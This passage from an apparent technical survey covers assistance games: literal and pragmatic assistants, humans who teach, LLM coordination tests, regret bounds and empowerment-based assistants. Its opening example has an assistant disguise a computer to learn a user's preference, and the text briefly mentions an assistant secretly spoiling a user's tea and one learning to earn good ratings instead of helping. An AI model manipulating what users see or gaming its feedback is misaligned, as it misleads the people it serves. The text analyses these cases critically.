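Suppose the human picks one of two computers for a small job, and the assistant will later pick one for a bigger job. She has a strong preference between computers built for graphics processing and ordinary ones, worth 10 on the later job. She also has a weak preference between AMD and Intel processors, worth 1 now. The assistant knows neither preference and considers all the possibilities equally likely. Both of today's computers are ordinary, one with an AMD processor and the other with an Intel, so her choice reveals only the weak preference. The assistant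 can learn the strong preference by making one of the computers look like a graphics computer.

| What the assistant does | Reward now | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows her the real choice | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Disguises one computer | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Shows her the real choice and asks | 1 | 10 | 11, less the cost of asking |

She loses half a point on average because the disguise stops her from picking her favourite processor. The disguise is better than asking her only if she would lose more than that by answering a question. Emmons and colleagues point out that asking before every decision would be a nuisance, but in this example one answer would cover every later job. They also prove that if the two can communicate freely in both directions, she can act naively and the assistant never has to interfere.

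They avoid calling this deception because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. She would know that the graphics computer on her screen might not be real. A user who didn't know the policy would be wrong about what she was choosing, much as the man was when the assistant secretly made his tea fail.

She could also reveal her strong preference without any disguise or question, by picking the left computer if she wants graphics computers later and the right one if she doesn't. This also earns 10.5 on average, since the computer she picks has her favourite processor only half the time. But she would have to give up reward now to inform the assistant, and the assistant would have to know what her choice meant.

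## A human who acts so as to teach

A person who knows that an assistant is learning from her has a reason to act differently than she would alone. In the paperclip example, the person gives up a little reward so that the robot responds better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly, even if other demonstrations would earn more reward.

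They also tested this in their grid simulation, where a robot watches a demonstration and then takes over. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and only the human knows the weights θ. Someone who ignores the robot goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. The teaching human instead chooses the path τ that maximises

$$\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

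Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the total of each feature along the path, $\phi_\theta$ is the average total the robot would expect from someone with her preferences, and η is the weight she puts on teaching. In one example, her path visits both high-reward areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did significantly better after demonstrations meant to teach, even though it still interpreted them as if she were acting alone.

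### Do people teach?

Good teachers choose examples that rule out other explanations. The set 2, 18, 202 conveys "even numbers" better than 2, 2, 2, although both fit. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Showing versus Doing* and ask whether people also teach through their actions. In one experiment, 59 people moved across a grid to one of three goals. Some only had to get there, while others had to show a partner which goal was right. For the two goals where the route mattered most, those showing a partner took the more revealing route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the others.

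In another experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour was either safe or cost points. Some were demonstrating the task and others were just doing it. The demonstrators kept to the safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over them. They made 1.38 return visits to tiles on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the rewards more accurately from the demonstrators' paths.

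These people were told to teach, and their bonus depended on it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. In five experiments, people changed their answers when they knew that an AI would learn from them. Each experiment had roughly 200–300 people, according to the university's account, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), people could have earned the most by accepting unfair offers, but they rejected them. The researchers think people rely on intuition when they train an AI. If so, an assistant designed to assume that people teach whatever would earn them the most money will misinterpret what they do.

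### A ceiling on what a literal assistant can learn

A *literal assistant* interprets a person's actions as if she were acting alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this assumption can limit what the assistant learns from an action, however rational the person is.

In their example, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and only the human knows the target shape. Two blocks are already stacked, each player has one left to place, and the human goes first. The target is either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side of the stack, or an L, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

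If she acts alone and wants the wide shape, her only good move is to put her block at the side. If she wants the L, the side and the top are equally good. So a block at the side is some evidence that she wants the wide shape, but she might also want the L.

More generally, suppose an action is among the $k$ best actions for one goal and the $m$ best for another, and the assistant gives the first goal a prior probability of $b$. A perfectly rational person who acts alone splits her choices evenly among the best actions, so she takes this one with probability $1/k$ under the first goal and $1/m$ under the second. By Bayes' rule, the assistant's belief in the first goal becomes

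$$\frac{b/k}{b/k+(1-b)/m}=\frac{mb}{mb+k(1-b)}$$

This is below 1 unless the assistant was certain to begin with. Making her more rational can't raise it, because the formula already assumes she never makes a mistake. If $k=m$, the belief doesn't change. With more than two goals, every goal for which her action is among the best keeps some probability.

For the blocks, $k$ is 1 and $m$ is 2. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for the wide shape, a block at the side raises it only to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8) = 1/3. The robot still gives the L twice the probability, so it puts its own block on top and completes the L. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have given the L a probability of 1 and completed it too. So if the robot's prior for the wide shape is below 1/3, nothing she does will get the wide shape built. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe such a robot as incorrigible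 over that step.

### Four levels of reasoning

To overcome this limit, the human and the assistant each reason about the other, at four levels. A *solo human* ignores the assistant. A *literal assistant* assumes that the human is a solo human. A *teaching human* expects a literal assistant and chooses her action with its response in mind. A *pragmatic assistant* assumes that the human is a teaching human.

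This only helps if the teaching human has a reason to prefer one of two actions that would be equally good if she were alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac provide that reason by making the literal assistant noisily rational, with its own rationality parameter $\beta_R$, so that it makes fewer mistakes when it is more certain of the goal.

Suppose $\beta_R$ is 1 and the prior for the wide shape is 0.2. If she puts her block on top, the literal assistant is sure that she wants the L. A block at the side is then worth 2 to the pair and a second block on top is worth 0, so the assistant wrongly chooses the top with probability $y = 0.12$. If she puts her block at the side, the assistant is less sure. It expects a reward of 2/3 from a block at the side and 4/3 from one on top, so it chooses the side with probability $x = 0.34$. The teaching human can expect the following rewards.

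| Where she puts her block | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | $2x$ = 0.68 | $2(1-x)$ = 1.32 |
| On top | $-2y$ = −0.24 | $2(1-y)$ = 1.76 |

If she wants the L, she now prefers the top, because the assistant is less likely to spoil the shape afterwards. If she wants the wide shape, she still prefers the side. Each action now indicates one goal, so a pragmatic assistant that sees a block at the side can infer that she wants the wide shape and put its own block there too. As her rationality parameter β grows, the probability the assistant assigns to the wide shape approaches 1, even from a prior of 0.2.

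The clumsy literal assistant exists only in the pragmatic assistant's model of the human's reasoning. Once she and the pragmatic assistant are using these signals, neither has a reason to stop. If she wanted the L and put her block at the side, the pragmatic assistant would put its block there too, and the pair would earn 0 instead of 2. Either convention worked equally well with the two cups, but here the opposite convention would be worse because she would have to misplace a block to ask for the wide shape.

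### When one action is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game if two conditions hold. First, the signals must be disjoint, meaning that no action that is best for the teaching human under one goal is also best under another. Second, after each signal, the right replies must still earn the pair as much as it could have earned if the assistant had known the goal from the start.

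The proof relies on the pragmatic assistant knowing the goal after the human's first action. Because signalling the goal doesn't reduce the reward available, the pair can still earn as much as a fully informed pair, which is the most any pair of policies can earn. Since the two share one reward, neither can gain by changing its policy alone. In the block example, they earn 2 whichever shape she wants.

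Many games don't meet these conditions. In the paperclip example, the human has only three actions, so she has to use the same action for different values of θ, and signalling can slightly reduce her reward. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) makes the related point that pragmatic reasoning doesn't guarantee a plan that distinguishes every possible goal.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore give an algorithm that checks both conditions before it returns a set of signals. Its running time grows in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and assistant actions, so it avoids the heavy computation that assistance games usually need. They leave open what to do when one action is the best signal for several goals.

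### How rational she has to be

The theorem describes the limit in which the human makes no mistakes, and real people may be far from it. In the block example, with a prior of 0.2 and $\beta_R$ at 1, a teaching human with the tea drinker's β of 1.39 raises the pragmatic assistant's belief in the wide shape only to 0.36 by placing her block at the side. This is barely above the ceiling of 1/3, and the assistant still builds the L. The belief would rise to 0.71 if her β were 5, and to 0.95 if it were 10.

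The value of $\beta_R$ matters too. If the literal assistant made no mistakes at all, it would complete the L wherever she put her block, and she would again have no reason to prefer either action. When $\beta_R$ is large and the prior $b$ for the wide shape is below 1/3, the advantage of the better action is only about

$$2e^{-\beta_R\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{2(1-3b)}{1+b}$$

Her own β has to grow faster than $e^{\beta_R\kappa}$ for the signal to stay clear as $\beta_R$ increases. With $b$ at 0.2 and $\beta_R$ at 10, the better action gains her about 0.0025, so she would need a β of about 550 before a block at the side led the robot to build the wide shape. If $b$ is 1/3 or more, a large $\beta_R$ doesn't cause this problem.

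A very small $\beta_R$ is also a problem, because the literal assistant then replies almost at random, and a person who wants the L gains little from making the assistant more certain. In this case, $\beta$ times $\beta_R$ has to be large.

The designer can avoid both extremes by setting $\beta_R$ to a moderate value such as 1, because $\beta_R$ describes an imaginary assistant. But the designer can't choose the human's $\beta$. The method also assumes that the human will notice and act on a small advantage that depends on the mistakes of an assistant she isn't working with.

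### When a clear signal costs something

Earlier work covers games in which the human gives up some reward in order to teach. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) look for an equilibrium in which the human chooses actions with the robot's interpretation in mind and the robot interprets them correctly. They tested it in a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes, using a parameter β that is lower when the human's choices are noisier. With a β of 5, the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a human who acted as if alone and a robot that interpreted the actions literally. With a β of 1, the success rates were 29% and 24%, so teaching helped little when the human's choices were very noisy.

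*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to compute such solutions. In one of its games, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and both recipes need bread and meat. The robot starts with the meat. The human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits a turn if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn if she were alone, but if she prepared bread, the robot might think she wanted soup. Because the robot expects her to choose tomatoes for soup, it can infer from her waiting that she wants a sandwich.

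They then ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with a robot that expected teaching and with one that didn't. Across all tasks, people were only marginally more successful with the robot that expected teaching, but they did significantly better with it when there were five possible recipes. Ten of the 12 preferred it. Many said they behaved the same way with both robots, although they knew which one expected to be taught. One said she always picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that people may teach without much prompting, but most participants had technical backgrounds, and each task lasted only two steps.

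### If she is not teaching

A pragmatic assistant can go wrong with someone who isn't trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that knows the pavement is allowed and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a human who is just walking to her goal takes either route with equal probability, while a human who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely and then sees the human take the pavement, a literal robot puts the probability that the grass is forbidden at 2/3. A pragmatic robot is certain that the grass is forbidden, and may be wrong if the human was just walking to her goal.

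The opposite mistake is to interpret a teacher literally. Milli and Dragan prove that this is never worse, in any game where the two share a reward. Let $U$ be the average reward for each pairing of human and assistant. Then

$$U(\text{teaching, pragmatic})\ge U(\text{teaching, literal})\ge U(\text{solo, literal})\ge U(\text{solo, pragmatic})$$

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic assistant is the best response to a teaching human, and the last holds because the literal assistant is the best response to a solo human. The middle one holds because a teaching human adapts to the literal assistant. The proof assumes only that adapting doesn't make things worse, so she can be irrational in other ways.

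They also tested the robots on the data that Ho and colleagues collected with coloured tiles. Each of the three colours could be safe or penalised, which gave eight possible reward functions, and the robot had to guess the right one from a person's path. As the theorem implies, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach it. The pragmatic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one even when people were trying to teach, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

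Part of the explanation may be that not everyone who tries to teach does so as the teaching model predicts. The solo model fit 89.7% of the people doing the task better than the teaching model did, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people demonstrating it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest acted as if alone, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one at 90%, so people must also depart from the teaching model in other ways that harm the pragmatic robot more.

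A more accurate model of the human did not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan found that a mixture of the solo and teaching models fitted people's actions much better than either model alone, but the pragmatic robot did no better when it used the mixture. They point out that a model that predicts actions better can be worse for inferring preferences.

We can put their example in terms of drinks. Suppose two of three tea drinkers touch the left cup and the other touches the middle cup, while two of six coffee drinkers touch the middle cup and the other four touch the right cup. An accurate model gives coffee drinkers a 1/3 chance of touching the middle cup and a 2/3 chance of touching the right cup. An inaccurate model swaps these two figures. Both models describe tea drinkers correctly. The accurate model gives the observed touches four times the probability that the inaccurate one does.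 But if the robot initially assigns tea and coffee equal probability, then with the accurate model it still does so after seeing a touch on the middle cup. With the inaccurate model, it puts the probability of coffee at 2/3, which is correct for this group because two of the three people who touched the middle cup drink coffee.

The inaccurate model does better here only because its error offsets a wrong prior, which puts the share of coffee drinkers at half its true value. But a model could also predict someone's actions well because it captures habits unrelated to what she wants.

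### Control over the outcome

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what the human does, and so gives her more control over the outcome, even if its model of her is wrong. Their block example illustrates both arguments. The table shows the reward for each pairing when both assistants give the wide shape a prior of 0.2 and make no random mistakes, and the human always picks one of her best actions. The averages assume that the prior is correct, meaning that one person in five wants the wide shape.

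| Assistant | Human | Reward if she wants the wide shape | Reward if she wants the L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Solo | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Teaching | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic | Solo | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Pragmatic | Teaching | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

These averages match Milli and Dragan's ranking. If nobody teaches, the pragmatic assistant loses 0.4 on average, because a solo human who wants the L puts her block at the side half the time, and the assistant then builds the wrong shape. The pragmatic assistant does better than the literal one only if more than half of the people teach.

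But the literal assistant never builds the wide shape, so the people who want it get nothing even if they try to teach. With the pragmatic assistant, everyone has an action that gets them the shape they want. This difference matters most if the assistant's prior is wrong. If the assistant still believes that one person in five wants the wide shape, but more than one in three do, the pragmatic assistant does better on average even if nobody teaches.

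A pragmatic assistant therefore does better than a literal one when its prior is wrong, but worse when the person isn't teaching. The extra control is of little use to someone who doesn't know about it. A woman who wants the L and sees the robot spoil it may not realise that she should have put her block on top, though she might learn this through repeated attempts.

In Malik and colleagues' simulated kitchen, the human and robot prepared the right recipe more than 90% of the time when the human taught, about 70% when she was rational but didn't teach, and about 40% when she was noisily rational and didn't teach. These figures are averages over robots trained with different models of her. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of more pragmatic. They think a simpler robot may be better if people can more easily predict what it will learn.

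### Several people with one assistant

A person who shares her assistant's reward has no reason to mislead it, but people with different preferences who share one assistant may have a reason to. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches each person's demonstration and then tries to do what is best for the group. Each person cares only about her own reward, so she may gain by exaggerating what she wants. In one of the paper's simulations, a person's best demonstration was honest when the other person's preferences were similar to hers, but not when they were very different.

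If the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does later, Allan Gibbard's theorem about voting applies. Suppose the robot follows a rule that involves no chance, and everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Then either the rule allows only two outcomes or one person decides the outcome.

Free signals make it easy for one person to teach her assistant, but they also make it free to mislead a shared one. Fickinger and colleagues therefore consider demonstrations that have real consequences for the person who gives them. Suppose each person makes $T$ choices and receives the reward from each, and the robot counts her most frequent choice as her vote. To cast a false vote, she has to choose something other than her favourite at least half the time. If each such choice costs her at least ε and she can gain at most $C$ from the robot's decision, lying doesn't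 pay when

$$T>\frac{2C}{\varepsilon}$$

For example, if she loses at least 1 by making a false choice and the decision is worth at most 10 to her, she has no reason to lie once she has to make more than 20 choices.

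## A human and an assistant who learn together

In the block game, a block on top was a natural way to ask for an L because the L needed a block there. Many signals have no such link to their meaning, so two partners can't settle on a convention for them just by reasoning about each other and have to learn one from experience.

Suppose a woman wants tea on half of her mornings and coffee on the other half, in no particular order. She asks by touching the left or the right cup and doesn't care which one she touches. She and the assistant together earn 1 if it brings the drink she wants and 0 otherwise. She either always touches left for tea and right for coffee or always does the reverse, and the assistant considers these two conventions equally likely.

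An assistant that sees only her touches can never learn which convention she uses, because her touches look like fair coin tosses under either one. If it guesses that left means tea, it is equally likely to be right every morning or wrong every morning. If it always brings tea, it will be right half the time. Every other strategy also succeeds half the time on average.

The assistant can learn her convention from a single reward. Suppose she touches left and the assistant brings tea. If the reward is 1, left means tea, and if it is 0, left means coffee. Either way, the assistant can bring the right drink from the next morning on, as long as she keeps to her convention.

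The assistant can also learn what her touches mean without rewards if it knows that she wants tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on 30%. Each left touch then multiplies the odds that left means tea by 7/3, and each right touch divides them by 7/3. After ten mornings with seven left touches, the odds are about 30 to 1. But the assistant must know which drink she wants more often. If it knows only that she wants one of them 70% of the time, frequent left touches could mean that she prefers tea and left means tea, or that she prefers coffee and left means coffee.

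Agreeing on a convention gets harder if she is learning too. Suppose the two start with opposite conventions and each switches after a failure. They both switch after the first morning, fail again, switch back, and never agree. If only the assistant switches, they succeed from the second morning on. They can also get stuck in a useless habit. If she always touches left and the assistant always brings tea, neither can do better by changing alone, and they succeed only half the time.

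### Strangers without a convention

*Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of cooperating with a stranger without practice or a shared convention. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) studies it in Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards and give each other hints. Swapping the colours of the cards leaves the game unchanged, so a convention that depends on a particular colour is arbitrary. Agents that train with copies of themselves often adopt such conventions, which then fail with anyone else. Other-play trains agents not to rely on them, but using it requires knowing which swaps leave the game unchanged. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this requirement by training agents at several levels, much like the four levels of reasoning in the block game.

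Language models have the same difficulty. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested them on a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can turn a light on or off to tell a partner which it is. The pair earn 10 if the partner guesses correctly and lose 10 if not. The first player can also give up 5 to let the partner see the animal. A pair who shared either convention for the light would earn 10, but strangers have no shared convention, so they do best to reveal the animal and earn a guaranteed 5 overall.

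In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither convention was better but still turned the light on for a cat. GPT-5.2, playing the partner, wrote that it was natural for the light to mean a dog. When GPT-5.2 played the first role, it paid to show the animal about 75% of the time. This fell to about 5% when the researchers told it that its partner was a copy of itself, and it turned the light on for both cats and dogs. More capable models did not reliably do better.

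A short written rule against arbitrary conventions led the models to choose the guaranteed 5. But the same rule stopped the players from building a convention in games that gave them time to do so.

### The repeated game

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a human and an assistant who have that time. Their game lasts $T$ rounds, and the sequence of the human's preferences is fixed in advance. In round $t$ she sees her preference $\theta_t$ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant sees this reward, unlike the observers who saw only a newcomer's choice of café. Only the human can tell what a different response would have earned, because she knows $\theta_t$.

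They measure success by *assistance regret*, which compares the pair with the best two fixed policies in hindsight:

$$R_T^{\alpha}=\alpha\,\max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta_t\big)$$

The second sum is the total reward the human and assistant received with the policies they used in each round. When α is 1, the pair must match the best joint reward. The main theorems set α to 1 − 1/e, so the pair only has to reach about 63% of that reward.

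### Choosing both policies at once

Finding the best pair of policies is hard even for a single planner who controls both players. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5<sup>15</sup> pairs, or about 30 billion.

The search is easier if we treat the assistant's policy as a menu. Suppose there are six things the human might want for breakfast, all equally likely, and the assistant can bring one of three trays. Tray A satisfies wants 1, 2 and 3, tray B satisfies 4, 5 and 6, and tray C satisfies 1, 2, 4 and 5. The human has two signals, so the assistant's policy is a menu of at most two trays, one for each signal. Once the menu is fixed, she can send the signal that gets her the best tray. For any one preference, a menu is therefore worth as much as its best option, and the planner only has to choose the menu.

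Adding tray A to an empty menu satisfies three wants, but adding it to a menu that already has tray C satisfies only one more. A function is *submodular* if adding an item to a set never helps more after the set has grown. Fast methods can find a good set under such a function, but not always the best one. For example, a greedy planner would take tray C first and end up satisfying five of the six wants, while trays A and B together satisfy all six.

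The planner that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use first solves an easier problem, in which a menu can contain fractions of responses, and then rounds the answer to a real menu. The rounding is where it may lose up to 37% of the reward. Suppose there are ten signals, and the fractional menu gives the response she needs a one-tenth share under each of them. The easier problem counts her as fully satisfied because the shares add up to 1. If the planner then draws a response for each signal independently, the probability that at least one of them is the response she needs is

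$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$$

With more signals, this probability falls towards 1 − 1/e but never below it.

### A steady human and a quick assistant

In the real game, nobody controls both players, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the human run the planner herself, using the preferences she has had so far. The planner gives her a policy for each player, and she follows her own. The assistant doesn't know the policy planned for it and has to find good responses from the rewards.

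Comparing what they earn with what the planned pair would have earned splits the regret into two parts:

$$R_T^\alpha=\underbrace{\big(\alpha\cdot\text{best pair}-\text{planned pair}\big)}_{\text{cost of planning}}+\underbrace{\big(\text{planned pair}-\text{actual reward}\big)}_{\text{cost of coordination}}$$

The loss from coordinating depends on how often the plan changes and how quickly the assistant adapts. If the plan changes $p$ times, this loss is at most the assistant's *tracking regret*, which is how much worse it does than a benchmark policy that may change $p$ times. The human should therefore change policy rarely, and the assistant should adapt fast. In the pair who both switched after every failure, the assistant adapted fast, but the human changed policy too often.

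To keep the plan steady, the planner rarely changes its fractional menu and uses the same random numbers each time it rounds, so the same fractional menu always gives the same real menu. The assistant runs a separate learner for each human action. In the cups example, it would have one for left touches and one for right touches. Each learner needs only the list of available responses and the reward that followed the one it chose.

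The first main theorem follows from this. The planner loses about $\sqrt T$ and changes its plan about $\sqrt T$ times. The assistant's tracking regret grows like $\sqrt{pT}$, and with $p=\sqrt T$ this is

$$\sqrt{\sqrt T\cdot T}=T^{3/4}$$

If we ignore constants and logarithms, the pair fall short of the 63% benchmark by 0.1 per round over 10,000 rounds and by 0.01 per round over 100 million.

However, the bound also contains the factor $M_H^{5/4}M_A^{3/4}$, which can be large, where $M_H$ and $M_A$ are the numbers of human and assistant actions. With ten of each, the factor is 100, and the bound guarantees nothing until about 100 million rounds have passed. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues think the bound may depend on the number of actions more strongly than necessary.

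### A code agreed beforehand

The regret falls to about $\sqrt T$ if the players agree on a code before the game. Whenever the plan changes, the human signals "new policy" with a secret sequence of actions, then spells out the assistant's new policy.

With two signals and four drinks, the assistant has 16 policies, so she can specify one in four touches. For a game of 10,000 rounds, the secret sequence takes 27 touches. The players draw it at random after the list of preferences is fixed, so the chance that her ordinary touches reproduce it by accident during the game is less than 1 in 10,000. Each change of plan takes 31 rounds instead of a long period of trial and error. With about $\sqrt T$ changes, the total is again about $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

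No pair of algorithms can guarantee that regret, measured against the full reward of the best pair, grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. The proof uses a game in which the human has only one action and the assistant has to guess which of two preferences is slightly more common. If the difference is small enough, $T$ rounds are too few to detect it.

With the code, the assistant doesn't need to learn from rewards, because the human tells it what to do. But the code is a shared convention, which the pair with the cups lacked. Whether partners can achieve the faster rate without such a convention is an open question.

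### Why 63%

The breakfast trays also show why no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction. If the human's signals don't affect the reward, the best policy for a pair with $k$ signals is to use the $k$ trays that together satisfy the most wants. This is the *maximum coverage* problem. Guaranteeing a fraction above 1 − 1/e is NP-hard, so an efficient method for doing it would also solve a huge class of problems thought to have no efficient solution.

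A learning algorithm with a better guarantee would provide such a method. We could turn any coverage problem into an assistance game, draw preferences at random and let the algorithm play both the human and the assistant. If its average regret became small, at least one of the policies it used would solve the coverage problem better than any efficient method should be able to. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues conclude that no such algorithm exists unless RP = NP. That would mean fast algorithms that use random numbers could solve all of those problems, which most computer scientists doubt.

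This limit applies to large games. In the two-cup example, the assistant has only four policies, so a planner can compare them all and aim for the full reward.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. If the human wants tea on 70% of mornings, an assistant that ignores her and always brings tea gets 70% of the best joint reward, which is more than the theorem guarantees. The algorithm may do much better than its guarantee, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues report no experiments measuring how much better.

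### Preferences that react to the past

The other limit applies when preferences depend on earlier rounds. Suppose there are three preferences and two signals, and the assistant earns 1 only if it names the human's preference. An opponent picks each preference after seeing all the earlier rounds. It knows how likely each player is to make each choice in the next round, but not what they will choose.

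If the pair have a better than even chance of success with the first preference, the assistant must read some signal as the first preference more than half the time. The same goes for the second preference, which needs a different signal. There are only two signals, so whichever one the human sends for the third preference, the assistant will read it correctly less than half the time. The opponent can therefore always find a preference that gives the pair at most an even chance, and they earn no more than $T/2$ on average.

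With hindsight, at least one of the three preferences came up in no more than a third of the rounds. A pair that gave each of the other two its own signal would have earned at least $2T/3$. The regret is therefore at least

$$\tfrac23T-\tfrac12T=\tfrac16T$$

and playing for longer doesn't reduce the average loss. The argument relies on the two players making their random choices separately.

This figure compares the pair with the full reward of the best policies. If the pair is instead compared with 63% of that reward, the same argument proves nothing for three preferences, because 0.63 × 2/3 is less than a half. With five preferences and four signals, it does rule out success by that standard.

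What people want does depend on the past. Someone may want tea today because she had coffee yesterday. But she isn't trying to choose the drink her assistant is least likely to bring, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary changes like this are a serious problem.

### What the guarantee requires

The $T^{3/4}$ result requires the assistant to see the reward in every round and the human to follow the prescribed algorithm. With two cups, she can do this by choosing a convention and keeping to it. In a larger game, she would have to solve an optimisation problem as she played, which no real person would do.

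The assistant's part is more robust. If the human ignores the algorithm and keeps to a fixed policy of her own, the assistant's learners will still approach the best response to it, because their learning doesn't depend on her reasons for acting. The pair may still do much worse than the best possible pair, for example if she always touches the left cup.

The rewards are harder to obtain. She could rate every drink, but the assistant might then learn to earn good ratings instead of helping, as in the example of the user who judged an installation by its log.

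If the rewards are accurate, the pair can do well without the assistant identifying her preferences or her policy. Suppose the assistant brings tray A after every left touch and earns a reward of 1 each time. It doesn't know which of the tray's three items she wanted, and doesn't need to. It also doesn't need a behavioural model, because it never has to infer what she wants from her touch.

### Keeping her options open

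An assistant that sees no rewards can still help if the human can see what it brings. Suppose it always brings tea after a left touch and coffee after a right touch, without knowing what she means by them. If she uses the opposite convention, she gets the wrong drink on the first morning, notices, and switches. From then on she gets what she wants. She can learn the assistant's convention because its responses stay fixed, and either convention would have worked equally well.

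This assistant needs a reason to respond to her touches instead of always bringing tea, and *empowerment*, a measure of how much someone's actions affect what happens next, can provide one. If she touches each cup half the time and her touch determines the drink, the touch carries one bit of information about the outcome, compared with none if the assistant always brings tea.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train assistants to increase this quantity over time. They define *effective empowerment* as

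$$\mathcal E(\pi_H,\pi_A)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,I\big(a^H_t;\,s^+\mid s_t\big)\Big]$$

where $s^+$ is a situation drawn from the future and $I$ is the mutual information between it and her present action. Earlier methods looked for the most influence she could have under any policy. This one measures the influence she has when she acts as she normally does, which an assistant can estimate by watching. It does have a strange consequence. If she goes through the same door every time, her choice carries no information, so unlocking a second door that she never uses adds nothing to her effective empowerment.

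They also prove a link between empowerment and reward. If $J$ is the average reward of a Boltzmann-rational human with rationality parameter β, then for a sufficiently long horizon,

$$J\;\ge\;\frac{e}{\beta}\,\sqrt{\mathcal E}$$

More empowerment therefore raises a lower bound on her average reward. Her actual reward may be far above this bound, so it can still fall while empowerment rises. The average is also taken over many possible reward functions, spread so evenly that no situation is more likely to be valuable than any other. This even spread is an assumption about what people want, and the theorem that justifies the assistant depends on it even though the assistant doesn't infer what she wants.

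Myers and colleagues tested the method in the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Earlier empowerment method | Assistant that infers rewards | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 36.7 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
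| Cramped room | 91.3 | 5.1 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen. But compared with a random assistant, the one that inferred rewards was no better in the ring and much worse in the cramped room, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a good inference method would do. In the ring, the empowering assistant helped without inferring what the human was cooking. It waited for her to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a second pot was nearly full.

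### Finishing the obvious code

The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* is also meant to empower its user. It writes only the predictable parts of a program. Typing predictable text gives a programmer little influence over the result, because anyone else would have typed the same. If the assistant types it for her, she reaches the next decision sooner.

For training, the researchers take a program, cut it off at a random point, and find the longest continuation that satisfies

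$$-\log_2\hat\pi(\text{continuation}\mid\text{program so far})<\eta$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the probability that a language model assigns. In the simulations η was 0.32, so the model had to give the whole continuation a probability of at least 80%. If the next three words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9, their joint probability is 0.81 and the assistant learns to suggest them. If the fourth has a probability of 0.6, the joint probability falls to 0.49, so the assistant learns to stop before it.

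A language model playing the programmer solved competition problems at a much higher rate with this assistant than with assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of words. Eighteen people then tried both this assistant and an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit.

| | Empowering assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
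| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Most participants (78%) said they would rather use the empowering assistant. They also tended to find its suggestions more relevant, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The figures imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from the empowering assistant and 21 from the other, so they may have preferred it mainly because it interrupted them less. In this study η was 4, which lets the assistant suggest text whose probability is as low as 6%, so this assistant was much less cautious than the one in the simulations. All the tasks were competition problems, where the programmer's goal is clear from the start.

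### When more options are the wrong aim

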